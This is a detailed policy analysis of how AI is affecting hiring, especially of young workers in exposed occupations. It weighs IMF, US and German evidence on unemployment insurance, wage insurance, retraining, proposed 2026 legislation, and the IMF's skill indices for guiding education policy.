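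Firms' explanations for layoffs are of limited help in judging AI's effect on jobs. Fortune reports that Amazon announced 16,000 job cuts in January 2026, bringing its total since October to more than 30,000, while it was pushing ahead with AI. Amazon said it was trying to cut bureaucracy and did not attribute the cuts to the technology. Other firms have an incentive to blame AI for layoffs, because that sounds better to investors than weak sales.

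Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) argued that sluggish demand, inflation and restructuring affected overall hiring more than AI did. That was reasonable in October 2025 and may still be true of total hiring. The evidence that AI slowed hiring is stronger for young workers in exposed occupations, because two different sources of US data show the same slowdown and the main rival explanations account for only part of it. The evidence is weakest for attributing the 1.5 million missing jobs to AI, because there is no comparison group.

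### Why Georgieva saw "no apparent impact"

On 15 October 2026, the day the IMF released its Asia-Pacific outlook, Georgieva wrote in her blog post that there was "no apparent impact on the job market" so far. The same post mentions the 10 percent fall in demand for exposed occupations in Asia. The two statements are compatible because nearly all the losses that researchers have found are relative:

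| What the researchers counted | What they compared it with | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| US workers aged 22-25 in exposed occupations | Workers of the same age in less exposed occupations | 19 percent lower |
| Junior workers at US firms adopting generative AI | Junior workers at other firms | About 9 percent lower |
| Advertisements for replaceable occupations in high-income countries | Advertisements for less replaceable occupations | 5.8 percent lower |
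| Advertisements for exposed occupations in 19 Asian economies | Advertisements for less exposed occupations | Nearly 10 percent lower |
| US white-collar jobs | Their 2005-19 trend | About 4.5 percent lower |

These gaps could exist even while total employment grew, as it did in the United States. White-collar jobs fell by 700,000 after April 2023, but the rest of the economy added 4.4 million, so total employment rose by 3.7 million. A gap between occupations can also count one change twice, as happens when jobs move between areas. A graduate who works in a café instead of becoming a junior analyst lowers employment in exposed occupations and raises it in less exposed ones, but leaves the total unchanged. The next day, Georgieva described young people making that move.

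The people affected are also a small part of the workforce. If 40 of every 1,000 workers would normally be people in their early twenties in exposed jobs, a 19 percent shortfall in that group would remove fewer than 8 jobs per 1,000, even if none of those young people found other work. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) also notes that total employment has changed only slightly because employment is stable among older workers and in less exposed occupations.

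Slower hiring is also harder to see than layoffs. A factory closure puts hundreds of people on unemployment benefit in one week. A firm that recruits 20 graduates instead of 30 creates no new benefit claims, and first-time jobseekers in the United States generally cannot claim. Some of the graduates who are not hired will stay at university or take other jobs, so they are not counted as unemployed. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that natural disasters, economic disruptions and seasonal trends move both benefit claims and the unemployment rate, so the effect of AI is difficult to isolate.

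Georgieva's statement is therefore fair for total employment but too broad for the job market, because AI does appear to affect some people, such as a 23-year-old applying for customer service work in 2026. She qualified her statement in the same sentence, writing that it was "still too early to predict the toll on employment". On the panel the next day, according to Kurtenbach, Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, compared AI with the growth of world trade, which brought an overall benefit while many millions of people lost their livelihoods.

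The total may also look healthy partly because the economy has been growing. Lee reports that the IMF's Asia-Pacific study sets out three possible paths: a slow one, in which obstacles hold AI back; a fast one, in which its effects on jobs emerge in the next recession; and a more disruptive one. The fast path is plausible because firms often put off unpopular job cuts until a downturn forces them to act. A company that had learned to manage with fewer clerks while the economy was growing might then lay off many at once and not rehire them when sales recovered.

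## How income support and job programmes could help displaced workers

Governments can replace part of displaced workers' lost pay, help them find new jobs, or do both. In a simulation for the IMF's 2024 fiscal note, Brollo and colleagues found that the two kinds of help work best together. Retraining has had less encouraging results in evaluations of real programmes, but wage insurance, a form of income support, has done well in the United States. Most of this help starts when somebody loses a job, whereas AI so far seems mainly to have reduced hiring.

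### Four kinds of support

Suppose an insurance company lays off a claims clerk who earned $44,000 a year. Unemployment insurance would pay her part of that wage for a limited time while she looked for work. If she then took a job at $36,000, wage insurance would make up part of the $8,000 difference. If she stayed out of work until her benefits ran out, social assistance might provide cash to her household. An active labour-market programme might also pay for a course, help her apply for jobs or subsidise an employer who hired her.

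| Support | What it pays for | When it starts | Whom it often misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment insurance | Part of the old wage, for a limited time | After a job loss | First-time jobseekers, temporary and gig workers, the long-term unemployed |
| Wage insurance | Part of the gap between the old wage and a lower new one | When a displaced worker takes a worse-paid job | People who find no work or have no old wage |
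| Social assistance | Cash or other help for poor households | When household income is low enough | People whose partner still earns a good wage |
| Active labour-market programmes | Training, job-search help, hiring subsidies | Usually after someone asks for help at a job centre | People who cannot afford to study or have no childcare |

Most income support does not cover a 23-year-old who never gets a first office job. She has no wage to insure and has usually not worked long enough to claim unemployment benefit. If she lives with her parents, their income may also rule out social assistance. The most likely support for her is job-search help and training.

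### Who receives unemployment benefits

Almost half of unemployed workers in advanced economies receive unemployment benefits, according to Brollo and colleagues. In most emerging and developing economies, very few do. Many people there work informally, without a contract or payroll taxes, so governments have no record of their wages and mostly help them through social assistance.

Even in rich countries, unemployment benefits usually last less than a year and shrink over time. Most US states pay them for no more than 26 weeks, which is short by OECD standards. Rules about how long someone must have worked exclude many temporary workers and people entering or re-entering the labour market. Benefits also differ between occupations, and workers often cannot take their entitlements with them when they change jobs, which is a problem if AI forces them to change occupation.

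The IMF's *Fiscal Policy Can Help Broaden the Gains of AI to Humanity* (2024) points out that workers in poorer countries are less exposed to AI but also less protected from it. They tend to have few savings and poor access to credit, so the same unemployment benefit could help them more than it would help workers in a rich country. Governments can use digital technology to pay more people quickly, but the cost rises with the number of people paid.

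### How the 2024 simulation works

Brollo and colleagues modelled an economy with two equally large sectors, each using workers, ordinary equipment and automated equipment that can replace workers. They then raised the productivity of automated equipment in one sector by 300 percent by 2030 and left the other sector as it was.

The researchers set the size of this shock so that employment in the affected sector would eventually fall by 20 percent. They based this on a projection by the consulting firm McKinsey that automation could replace 20 to 30 percent of the time people spend on work activities by 2030. But McKinsey's figure includes time saved by people who keep their jobs. The model treats all of that time as lost jobs, so it may overstate displacement. The model also assumes the 20 percent fall rather than predicting it, so the figure is not an IMF forecast.

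Before the shock, 7 percent of workers are unemployed, and an unemployed person has a 45 percent chance of finding a job in any quarter. Workers can look for jobs in both sectors, but retraining someone from the other sector costs the employer money, so firms advertise fewer jobs during the transition. Unemployed people have no savings and live mainly on their benefit:

benefit = replacement ratio × last quarter's wage + a constant

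The replacement ratio, the share of the wage that unemployment insurance replaces, starts at 50 percent. The constant stands for other advantages of being out of work, such as time to cook or repair things at home.

The researchers then compared three policies with doing nothing. The first permanently raises the replacement ratio by 1 percentage point. The second raises it only while unemployment is more than 1 point above normal:

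rise in replacement ratio = 0.6 × rise in unemployment

If unemployment rose from 7 to 9 percent, for example, the replacement ratio would rise from 50 to 51.2 percent. The note's annex lists the factor as 0.4, which would make the new ratio 50.8 percent. The third policy combines this temporary rise with active labour-market programmes. Dabla-Norris's slides on the research, *AI and Role of Fiscal Policies* (2025), describe these programmes as subsidies for training workers.

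### What the simulation found

With no new policy, unemployment rises for a time and unemployed people have to cut their spending sharply. After about 15 years the economy settles, with wages about 15 percent higher and unemployment lower than at the start, because the sector without automation has taken on more workers than the automated sector lost.

| Policy | Spending by unemployed people | Unemployment |
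|---|---|---|
| No change | Falls sharply | Rises for a time, then settles below its starting level |
| Permanent benefit increase | Falls less | Higher, because people search less hard |
| Temporary benefit increase | Falls less | Less harm to job search than from the permanent increase |
| Temporary increase plus job programmes | Falls less | Rises less, and workers change sector sooner |

Of the two benefit increases, the temporary one improved overall welfare more, where welfare is the model's measure of how well off people are. Adding job programmes also limited the fall in wages during the transition. Brollo and colleagues chart unemployment over time but give no peak rates in the text. When they made the productivity shock about half as large, the results were similar in direction and the transition was milder.

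They also modelled poorer countries, where they assumed that automation would arrive more gradually. One group of countries responded strongly two and a half years after the shock began. The other responded less strongly and did not start its job programmes until year five. The faster group had a much easier transition and gained from higher productivity sooner.

Taxes on labour income pay for all the policies, and they rise or fall every quarter to balance the budget. The researchers don't give the policies' cost in their account of the simulation, but the model's settings allow a rough estimate for benefits. If everyone earns the same wage and every unemployed person claims, a 50 percent benefit costs about 3.8 percent of total wages when unemployment is 7 percent. At 9 percent unemployment, it costs about 4.9 percent, because more people claim and fewer pay tax. The temporary increase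 adds only about 0.1 percentage points to the 4.9 percent, and the job programmes would cost extra.

The tested policies are also small. Under that estimate, someone who used to earn $1,000 a week would get $512 instead of $500. The simulation is therefore a reasonable argument for making benefits rise and fall with unemployment, but it is of little use for judging larger reforms. Benefits in the model also never run out, so it can't be used to test the longer-lasting payments that Brollo and colleagues recommend.

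The paper's case for job programmes is weaker still, because its model assumes that they work. In the model, a programme reduces the cost of hiring someone from the other sector. If real training does not prepare clerks for other work, the combined policy loses most of its advantage.

### Benefits and the incentive to work

Economists disagree about how generous unemployment insurance affects employment. Higher benefits may lead people to look less hard for work. But someone with no income may have to take the first job available, and benefits give them time to find one that uses their skills.

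Brollo and colleagues found some support for the second argument when they studied the spread of industrial robots across US commuting zones from 2000 to 2007. Robots reduced employment by similar amounts in states with high and low benefits. But wages fell about two-thirds less in the more generous states, especially for workers without a college degree, possibly because workers there had time to find jobs that suited them better. Social assistance also seemed to help. One more robot per thousand workers raised the poverty rate by 0.3 percentage points on average, but most of that increase disappeared where cash assistance for poor families was more generous.

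The January 2026 note is less favourable to benefits. Jaumotte and colleagues found that growing demand for new skills raised employment less in US areas where unemployment insurance was more generous. They conclude that governments should link benefits to retraining.

These findings may both be right, since robots destroyed jobs while new skills mostly accompanied job growth. Longer job searches might matter little when jobs are scarce but hold back employment when there are many. But both studies compare places that differ in other ways. A state with generous benefits may also have a higher minimum wage or stronger unions, so neither study isolates the effect of benefit policy. The result from Jaumotte and colleagues also covers all new skills, not just AI skills.

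### Unions and retraining in Germany

In German regions with the weakest unions, growing demand for new skills was associated with higher wages but lower employment. Employment did significantly better where unions were stronger, but the wage gain was slightly smaller. Jaumotte and colleagues suggest that unions protected existing jobs and may have accepted smaller raises in return.

Retraining showed a similar pattern. New skills reduced employment in regions where few workers were in retraining or apprenticeships, and the effect was less negative where more workers were. But the difference was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance. Regions with a lot of retraining may also have bigger firms or healthier industries, which would protect jobs anyway.

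The union result does not carry over easily to the United States, where employment gains were slightly smaller in areas with stronger unions, though again the difference was not significant. German unions often negotiate for a whole industry, and elected works councils give employees a say in how a company introduces new technology. Jaumotte and colleagues cite research in which this kind of representation reduced German workers' risk of losing their jobs to automation. Higher union membership in an American town would not by itself create the same arrangements.

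### Whether retraining works

Randomised trials are the best test of training, because people who sign up for a course may be more determined than those who don't and might have done better anyway. *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025) reviews two large American trials. A trial of the main federal training programme from 1987 to 1992 found no significant improvement in employment or earnings. A later trial of its successor found that one-to-one job counselling helped, but training had no positive effect in the first 30 months.

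Jacobs also describes a study of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a US programme for people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Four years after their layoffs, workers in the programme were still employed less and earned slightly less than similar workers outside it. Some of that loss is due to the time they spent in class, and the benefits of learning a new occupation may take longer than four years to show.

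The current federal programme runs under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act. In *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, Jacobs and Canedy (2026) examined more than 23 million records of participants from 2017 to 2023. Among those with enough data, 45 percent returned to the same industry and 27 percent to the same occupation. Jacobs and Canedy also scored each person from −1 to 1, with half the score for changes in pay and half for moving to less routine work. The median score was 0.01, or almost no change.

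That result is disappointing, and the true one is probably worse, because the scores exclude people who left the programme and found no job. But it mostly reflects job-search help, since only about 5 percent of participants received any training. Apprenticeships and other employer-led programmes had the best outcomes, although employers choose their apprentices and presumably pick promising ones. Routine work is also a poor proxy for work that AI can do. A warehouse packer who becomes a bookkeeper might score well for leaving routine manual work and still be more exposed to AI.

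### Retraining workers from AI-exposed jobs

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) gives a more hopeful account of the same federal programme. The researchers matched people who received training with similar people who received only job-search help, and used measures of AI exposure instead of measures of routine work. Customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks were among the most common exposed workers in the sample, according to a Harvard Gazette (2025) interview about the study.

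Before 2020, training raised the pay of workers from occupations highly exposed to AI by about $1,000 a quarter compared with the matched group. By 2022–24, the gain was $3,000 a quarter, or $12,000 a year. The researchers attribute this mainly to workers moving into less exposed occupations, and partly to courses that teach people to work with AI.

In an earlier version of the study, published in August 2025, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues reported that exposed workers who trained for other AI-intensive occupations gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 percent less than exposed workers who chose more general training. On average, a displaced office clerk might therefore do better to train as an electrician than as a data analyst. But they estimated that workers in 25 to 40 percent of occupations could earn more by moving to work that uses AI more heavily.

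These gains are surprisingly large compared with the trials, which found little or nothing. Part of the reason may be that the researchers can match people by age, education and earlier pay, but not by determination. In the August version, they also had the necessary occupation records for only 22 percent of those who trained. Most of the gains in that version came from recent years when employers were short of staff. A certificate may have been enough to get someone hired in 2022 but might not be in a recession, when many more displaced workers would be looking for training.

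The two recent studies are easier to reconcile with each other than with the trials. Jacobs and Canedy studied everyone who went through the programme, most of whom never took a course, while Hyman, Lahey and colleagues studied only the small group who did. Training may well help that group even if the programme as a whole does little to move people out of threatened work.

The evidence is better for courses designed around one industry, such as health care or computing. Brollo and colleagues cite US research in which these courses raised earnings by 14 to 38 percent in the year after training. Jacobs accepts that the results are very good but doubts that they would hold on a large scale. If a hospital needs 50 technicians and a college trains 50 people, all of them may find good jobs, but most won't if it trains 500. Retraining can change who gets the available jobs more easily than it can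 create new ones, though it does create some where employers can't find the skills they need.

### Wage insurance

Of these policies, wage insurance has the strongest evidence, although it comes from older workers who lost their jobs because of trade. Under TAA, displaced workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could receive up to half the difference in pay for up to two years. The claims clerk who went from $44,000 to $36,000 could have received up to $4,000 a year without having to take a training course.

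Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, used the age limit as a natural experiment by comparing workers who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs with workers just under 50, who had very similar careers but could not claim. Americans can qualify for disability benefits more easily from the age of 50, which also affects whether they work. To remove that effect, the researchers made the same comparison among workers from firms whose applications to the trade programme had failed.

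Workers who could claim wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to be employed during the first two years. Over four years they earned about $18,000, or 26 percent, more, not counting the insurance payments, mainly because they returned to work about three months sooner. By the fourth year, eligible and ineligible workers were equally likely to have a job.

The researchers found no sign that people eligible for wage insurance accepted lower wages, despite the risk that it could push people into bad jobs and leave them there. They also found no sign that it helped people leave declining industries, which some supporters had hoped it would do. The policy more than paid for itself, because the government saved on unemployment benefits and collected more tax.

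A national scheme might not fully repeat this success. If insured workers take jobs that other people would have had, total employment rises by less than the study suggests, and this matters more when millions of people are eligible. Results also depend on how a scheme is designed. A Canadian trial had only modest effects, partly because workers had to find full-time work within 26 weeks, and few people used a German scheme that required them to apply before starting the new job.

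Wage insurance may also suit a 55-year-old clerk better than a 30-year-old programmer. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of the same policy in Virginia, suggested that wage insurance and retraining might have similar long-run effects. An older worker has fewer years to benefit from a new qualification, so returning to work quickly makes sense. A younger worker might gain more from a course, even at the cost of a year's pay.

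### Aid only for workers displaced by AI

Some proposals would reserve extra help for people who lose their jobs to technology, partly because they may need it more than other unemployed people. A waiter laid off in a quiet winter can look for the same job in spring, while a translator may find that most translation work has gone for good. A targeted scheme is also cheaper than one for all unemployed people, and voters may accept it more readily if AI companies pay for it.

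Proving that AI caused a layoff is difficult. Suppose one insurer replaces 200 clerks with AI, another sends the work abroad, and a third loses customers to a rival that uses AI. The same skills have lost value at all three, but only the clerks at the first have a clear claim. Decisions would also depend heavily on employers' explanations for layoffs, which are unreliable. The trade programme faced this problem too. The US Department of Labor had to decide on applications from each group of workers, and it rejected some.

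The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* favours helping people who lose a job for any reason. That seems the better principle for basic income support, since a family's bills don't depend on why a job ended. It also avoids delays while officials investigate each job loss. Governments could still offer longer retraining to people whose occupation is shrinking, whatever the cause, and identify those occupations from employment data rather than employers' statements.

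Neither approach does much for a graduate whom no firm hires, since she has no lost job to claim for.

### Universal basic income

A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, would reach displaced workers without arguments about why they lost their jobs. People would also keep the payment when they found a job, whereas they can lose social assistance by working.

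The main objection to paying every adult is the cost. In a hypothetical country of 100 adults, seven of them unemployed, paying $1,000 a month to each unemployed person would cost $7,000 a month, while paying it to every adult would cost $100,000. The government could recover part of this by taxing people with good incomes, but it would still have to raise far more tax first. If it kept the total at $7,000, each adult would get only $70, and the unemployed would be much worse off.

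Brollo and colleagues advised against payments to everyone "at this point". They argued that AI's harm to the labour market was not widespread and that existing safety nets in most advanced economies gave more protection at lower cost. They preferred a guaranteed minimum income, which tops up poor households' incomes and shrinks gradually as they earn more, together with training and help finding work.

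Their argument still holds at the end of 2026, since total employment has not fallen. It would be weaker if AI made work scarce for most people, because unemployment insurance and retraining are both designed for people who can find another job. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that widespread displacement would require other policies. Jacobs likewise suggests reconsidering whether people should have to work to qualify for government benefits. Brollo and colleagues allowed for such changes by advising governments to keep reviewing who qualifies for social assistance.

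### Proposals in 2026

Members of the US Congress introduced several bills in 2026 to help workers displaced by AI. Many of them would create training programmes, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Two of the broader ones come from Democratic senators:

- **Make AI Work for Americans Act.** Mark Kelly's bill would create an "AI Horizon Fund", paid for by the industry, for job training, paid work that leads to a qualification, and a stronger safety net. Its supporters, quoted in Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), include the heads of the Teamsters and of a large teachers' union.
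- **Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act.** Ron Wyden announced this bill on 23 October. It would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits and extend them to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent. A "jobseeker's allowance" would help people whom ordinary insurance misses, such as gig workers. People displaced by technology could receive "Transition Wages" for up to 26 extra weeks while they retrained.

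Neither proposal is law. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that in October Wyden's bill was unlikely to pass because Democrats lacked a Senate majority. Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* proposes insurance for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Hertel-Fernandez's *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (2026) proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, partly to bring more workers into contact with unions. The German results give some support for involving unions in how firms adopt technology, but they do not show whether unions would run a benefit system well.

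Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for delay. This is most convincing for policies that would be useful anyway, such as closing gaps in unemployment insurance. Wyden's 52-week extension would start automatically, much like the temporary increase in the IMF simulation, so Congress would not have to pass a new law during a crisis. But its 8.5 percent unemployment threshold is high, and a slow loss of jobs through reduced hiring might never push unemployment that far. The jobseeker's allowance could matter more for the young people affected so far, if it also covers those who have never had a job.

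## How education and training would change

The IMF wants schools, universities and employers to prepare people before AI changes their work, whereas most income support starts after someone loses a job. Its January 2026 research introduced two indices to show which countries most need to train workers and which most need firms that will employ them. The indices are rough guides at best. There is good evidence that listing AI skills on a CV helps people get interviews, but little evidence yet that AI courses raise pay or employment.

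### What the IMF wants people to learn

Georgieva wants education to build cognitive, creative and technical skills that complement AI, as do Jaumotte and colleagues. For example, an accountant who only copies figures into a spreadsheet competes with AI, but one who can tell when an AI system has misread a contract becomes more useful as the system gets faster.

Jaumotte and colleagues ask for changes at every stage:

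- Schools should strengthen science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), give better career guidance and help pupils move into work.
- Universities should teach IT in every subject.
- Young people should have more apprenticeships and internships.
- Adults should have easy access to retraining in skills that employers want.

Data from nearly 18 million online profiles of US workers support the case for teaching IT in every subject. People with degrees in computing and other STEM subjects have nearly 60 percent of the skills in building AI systems, but skills in using AI are spread much more evenly across fields of study. A law student, for example, can learn to search case law with AI without taking a computing degree.

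The same profiles are weaker evidence for sending more people to university. Of the workers who list a new skill, 85 percent have at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 60 percent of those who list only older skills. But someone who graduated in 2005 cannot have studied a new skill such as TikTok marketing at university. Graduates more often work in offices that use new software, and many probably learned it there.

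Basic skills may matter more. Jaumotte and colleagues found that US areas with higher literacy and numeracy were more likely to take up new skills that first appeared in California. This is only a correlation, and such areas also have more professional jobs, which could explain it. But literacy and numeracy will not go out of date when software changes.

The evidence for creative skills is thinnest. Jaumotte and colleagues do not measure creativity, and they found that new skills are associated mainly with computer work and routine mental tasks such as bookkeeping. In the World Economic Forum article *Jobs and skills transformation*, Willige reports that employers value creativity and adaptability, and that these skills are among the hardest to automate. But they are often invisible in the job market because there are no agreed ways to measure them. Job advertisements may therefore understate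 the demand for creative people, and schools would struggle to show that they had taught creativity successfully.

### How the Skill Imbalance Index works

The Skill Imbalance Index compares a country's likely demand for new skills with its likely supply. Jaumotte and colleagues calculated it for 36 countries. Most of these countries have no detailed data on job advertisements, so the researchers projected both demand and supply from US patterns.

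They started with demand:

projected demand = sum of (E × N) ÷ sum of (E × P)

E is the number of people the country employs in an occupation. N is the number of US job advertisements that list a new skill, per US worker in that occupation, and P is the same ratio for all US job advertisements in that occupation. The sums run over all occupations. The result is the share of the country's job advertisements that would list new skills if employers in each occupation advertised as American ones do.

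Supply depends on what people study:

projected supply = 5 × sum of (G × S) ÷ population aged 20 to 24

G is the number of people who graduate in a field in one year, and S is the share of US graduates in that field with new skills. The researchers multiply by five because they compare one year's graduates with five years' worth of young people.

They then divide each result by the US figure, subtract supply from demand, and divide the difference by the largest gap found in any country. Scores can range from −1 to 1, and a positive score means demand exceeds supply.

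In an invented example, half of a country's workers are professionals, compared with 40 percent in the United States. US employers post 60 advertisements for every 100 professionals, 12 of which ask for a new skill, and 40 for every 100 other workers, 2 of which ask for one. At these rates, the country would have 50 advertisements for every 100 workers, and 7 of them, or 14 percent, would ask for a new skill. The United States would have 48, and 6 of them, or 12.5 percent, would ask for one.

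Suppose the country produces 80 graduates a year for every 1,000 people aged 20 to 24. Ten studied computing, where 60 percent of US graduates have new skills, and 70 studied other subjects, where 20 percent do. At those US rates, 20 graduates a year would have new skills, or 100 over five years, which is 10 percent of the age group. Suppose the equivalent US figure is 12.5 percent.

| | Invented country | United States | Ratio |
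|---|---|---|---|
| Projected demand | 14 percent | 12.5 percent | 1.12 |
| Projected supply | 10 percent | 12.5 percent | 0.80 |

The invented country's gap is 1.12 − 0.80 = 0.32. Among real countries, Luxembourg has the largest gap, at 1.19, because the IMF puts demand there at 1.51 times the US level and supply at 0.32 times. Dividing each gap by Luxembourg's gives Luxembourg a score of 1 and the invented country a score of 0.32 ÷ 1.19 = 0.27.

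The United States always scores zero on the index because both of its ratios are 1, whether or not it has the right number of skilled workers. If American employers were short of a million data analysts, the index would still show no imbalance there, and a country with the same proportional shortage would also score zero. Jaumotte and colleagues acknowledge that the index cannot measure shortages in numbers of people.

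### Readiness and preparedness

The Skill Readiness Index measures how well a country can supply new skills in future, but does not compare that supply with demand. It is the average of four scores: graduates with new IT skills, graduates with other new skills, the share of adults who take part in job-related learning, and adults' results in literacy, numeracy and problem-solving tests. An average country scores about 0.5. Ireland, Finland and Denmark lead the 23 countries with enough data, and Hungary, Italy and Chile come last.

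The older AI Preparedness Index, which Cazzaniga and colleagues published in 2024, covers only AI but measures more than workers' skills and labour-market policy. It also includes digital infrastructure, innovation and trade links, and regulation and ethics. A country with excellent schools but poor internet access could score well on readiness and badly on preparedness.

| Index | Main question | What goes into it |
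|---|---|---|
| Skill Imbalance Index | Is demand for new skills ahead of supply? | Occupations and graduates, projected from US patterns |
| Skill Readiness Index | Can the country supply new skills? | Graduates, adult learning and adult test results |
| AI Preparedness Index | Can the country adopt AI well? | Skills and labour policy, infrastructure, innovation, regulation |

The AI Preparedness Index has a correlation of 0.86 with projected demand for new skills and 0.61 with projected supply, where 1 is a perfect correlation. But its correlation with the Skill Imbalance Index is only 0.12. Countries that are well prepared for AI tend to have both more demand and more supply, and subtracting one from the other cancels most of that advantage. A country's preparedness is therefore almost no help in deciding whether it should put training or job creation first.

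### Sweden and Brazil, Ireland and Poland

The IMF advises countries where demand for skills exceeds supply, such as Sweden and Brazil, to put training first. It advises countries where supply exceeds demand, such as Ireland and Poland, to encourage firms to use existing talent. Jaumotte and colleagues add that Sweden and Brazil should teach IT across all subjects, and that Ireland and Poland should help firms to export.

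Sweden fits this description well. It ranks second of the 36 countries for projected demand for skills and 29th for supply of skills. Yet it ranks 11th of 23 on readiness. Graduates make up half of that score, so Sweden's adults must do well on the rest, which covers learning and tests. Sweden's shortage may be smaller than the Skill Imbalance Index indicates if firms can train their existing staff.

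Georgieva's blog post groups Brazil and Mexico with Sweden as countries with high demand and low supply, but Brazil's projected demand is the third-lowest of the 36 countries and Mexico's is the second-lowest. Their demand is high only relative to their even lower supply of graduates. If Brazil trained many more data analysts and did nothing else, some might find no suitable work at home. The IMF's advice for poorer countries, which combines training with support for new firms, seems to fit Brazil better than its advice for Sweden.

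Ireland's label can mislead in the same way. Its projected demand is above the US level and ninth-highest of the 36, but it scores lowest on the Skill Imbalance Index because it produces so many graduates, roughly 1.6 times the US share. Poland has a similar supply but slightly less demand than the United States, so the advice to stimulate demand suits it better. Neither result is a reason to cut back on education, since a large supply of graduates may be what attracts technology firms.

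### Finance, non-competes, takeovers and housing

Training only helps if firms can hire the people who complete it and workers can reach the jobs. Jaumotte and colleagues therefore also make recommendations about companies and housing, all supported by US data.

The researchers base their advice about finance on a comparison of companies listed on the US stock market. Demand for new skills grew faster at firms that could raise money easily, and at younger, more innovative and more productive firms. They measured each firm's finances at the start of the period, so the later growth in demand for new skills cannot have affected those measurements. But investors may lend more readily to firms that already have good plans for new technology. Listed companies are also mostly large, which makes them a poor guide to whether cheaper credit would lead a small Polish software firm to hire.

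New skills may do less to raise pay for workers with non-compete agreements, because workers who can't take a better offer from a competitor have little power to ask for a raise. The US results fit this explanation, since wages rose less with demand for new skills in states with stricter non-competes. But those states may differ in other ways that hold wages down.

Jaumotte and colleagues argue that competition authorities should also watch for "acqui-hires", takeovers mainly meant to gain another firm's staff. They cite press reports that Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and Apple bought the start-up Turi in 2016 partly because of the race for AI talent. To study such deals, they searched transcripts of US companies' calls with investors from 2010 to 2024 for terms such as "talent acquisition" and "labor shortage". Buyers that had used these terms in the three years before a takeover asked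 for fewer new skills in their job advertisements afterwards, while other buyers showed no material change.

The researchers conclude that the first group had bought the skills they would otherwise have advertised for. But their search terms also included "hiring freeze", and a company that has stopped hiring will post fewer advertisements whether or not it buys a rival. In the main text of the note, the researchers add that acqui-hires lead to more patents, but their detailed analysis found no statistically significant difference from other takeovers, and they say that these buyers were already more innovative. Acqui-hires are scrutinised because they might reduce competition, and none of this shows that they do. Limits on non-competes might make some of these deals unnecessary, since a firm that can hire engineers directly has less need to buy their employer.

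Jaumotte and colleagues found that new skills raised wages less in areas with tighter restrictions on building. Their advice to make housing more affordable is sensible, but the wage result is somewhat surprising. If high rents kept workers out of San Francisco, employers there would have to compete harder for people already living nearby, which should push wages up. The smaller wage gains may have another cause, such as firms expanding in cheaper cities instead.

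### How far to trust the indices

The Skill Imbalance Index's largest assumption is that US patterns hold everywhere. A Brazilian bookkeeper who works mostly on paper counts as needing as many new skills as an American one who uses cloud software. On the supply side, a computing graduate in Mexico counts as having learned as much as one in the United States. Jaumotte and colleagues left low-income countries out of a larger, 54-country version of the index because they doubted this assumption. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to Brazil and Mexico.

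They tested part of the assumption by identifying new skills separately in each of the six countries for which they had job advertisements. The skills were concentrated in similar occupations in all six, which gives the assumption some support. But the skills closely matched the US list only in the United Kingdom. The overlap was moderate in Germany and lower in Brazil, Denmark and South Africa.

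The graduate data also stop in 2021, and the researchers assumed that graduation rates stayed the same in 2022 and 2023. The index therefore misses any change in what students chose to study after ChatGPT's release. It leaves out migration too, so an Irish graduate who moves to London still counts as part of Ireland's supply.

The Skill Imbalance Index also leaves out retraining, because it counts only new graduates as supply. If Sweden followed the IMF's advice and taught half a million adults to use new software, its score would not change. Governments could use the index to start a discussion about priorities, but not to check whether their training policies had worked. The Skill Readiness Index is somewhat better for that purpose because it includes adult learning.

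AI may take over the technical skills that governments are paying to teach. More than half of new skills are in IT, yet Jaumotte and colleagues list software developers among the US occupations whose share of job advertisements shrank between 2021 and 2024. AI has become much better at programming since then. Jaumotte and colleagues acknowledge that AI's effect on demand for IT specialists is "ambiguous". This uncertainty is a good reason to teach everyone some IT, as they advise, and to be cautious about training many more programmers. It also weakens the index, which counts computing graduates as valuable supply regardless of what AI can do.

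### Whether AI training raises pay or employment

The clearest evidence that AI skills help people find work comes from an experiment in *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026). The researchers showed pairs of invented CVs for office assistant, graphic designer or software engineer jobs to 1,725 people with hiring experience, mostly in the United Kingdom and the United States, and asked which candidate they would interview. They chose at random which CVs listed AI skills, so the results cannot simply reflect more capable people choosing to learn those skills.

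AI skills raised the chance of an interview by about 8 to 15 percentage points. They also partly or fully offset the disadvantage of being about 60 or having less education. Recruiters who often used AI rewarded the skills more, while those hiring graphic designers were more sceptical.

Certificates added little for most candidates, who did almost as well by stating that they had AI skills. Office assistants without a degree were the main exception. A university certificate in AI raised their chance of an interview by up to 25 percentage points compared with having no AI skills. This is encouraging because office assistants do the kind of clerical work that AI can most easily automate.

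The experiment is a limited test of training because nobody took a course, got a job or received a wage. Microsoft, which sells AI, funded the work through its AI Economy Institute. Recruiters also had to choose one of two candidates, so AI skills could help one candidate only by hurting the other's chances. If every office assistant listed AI skills, the advantage would disappear unless employers also created more jobs.

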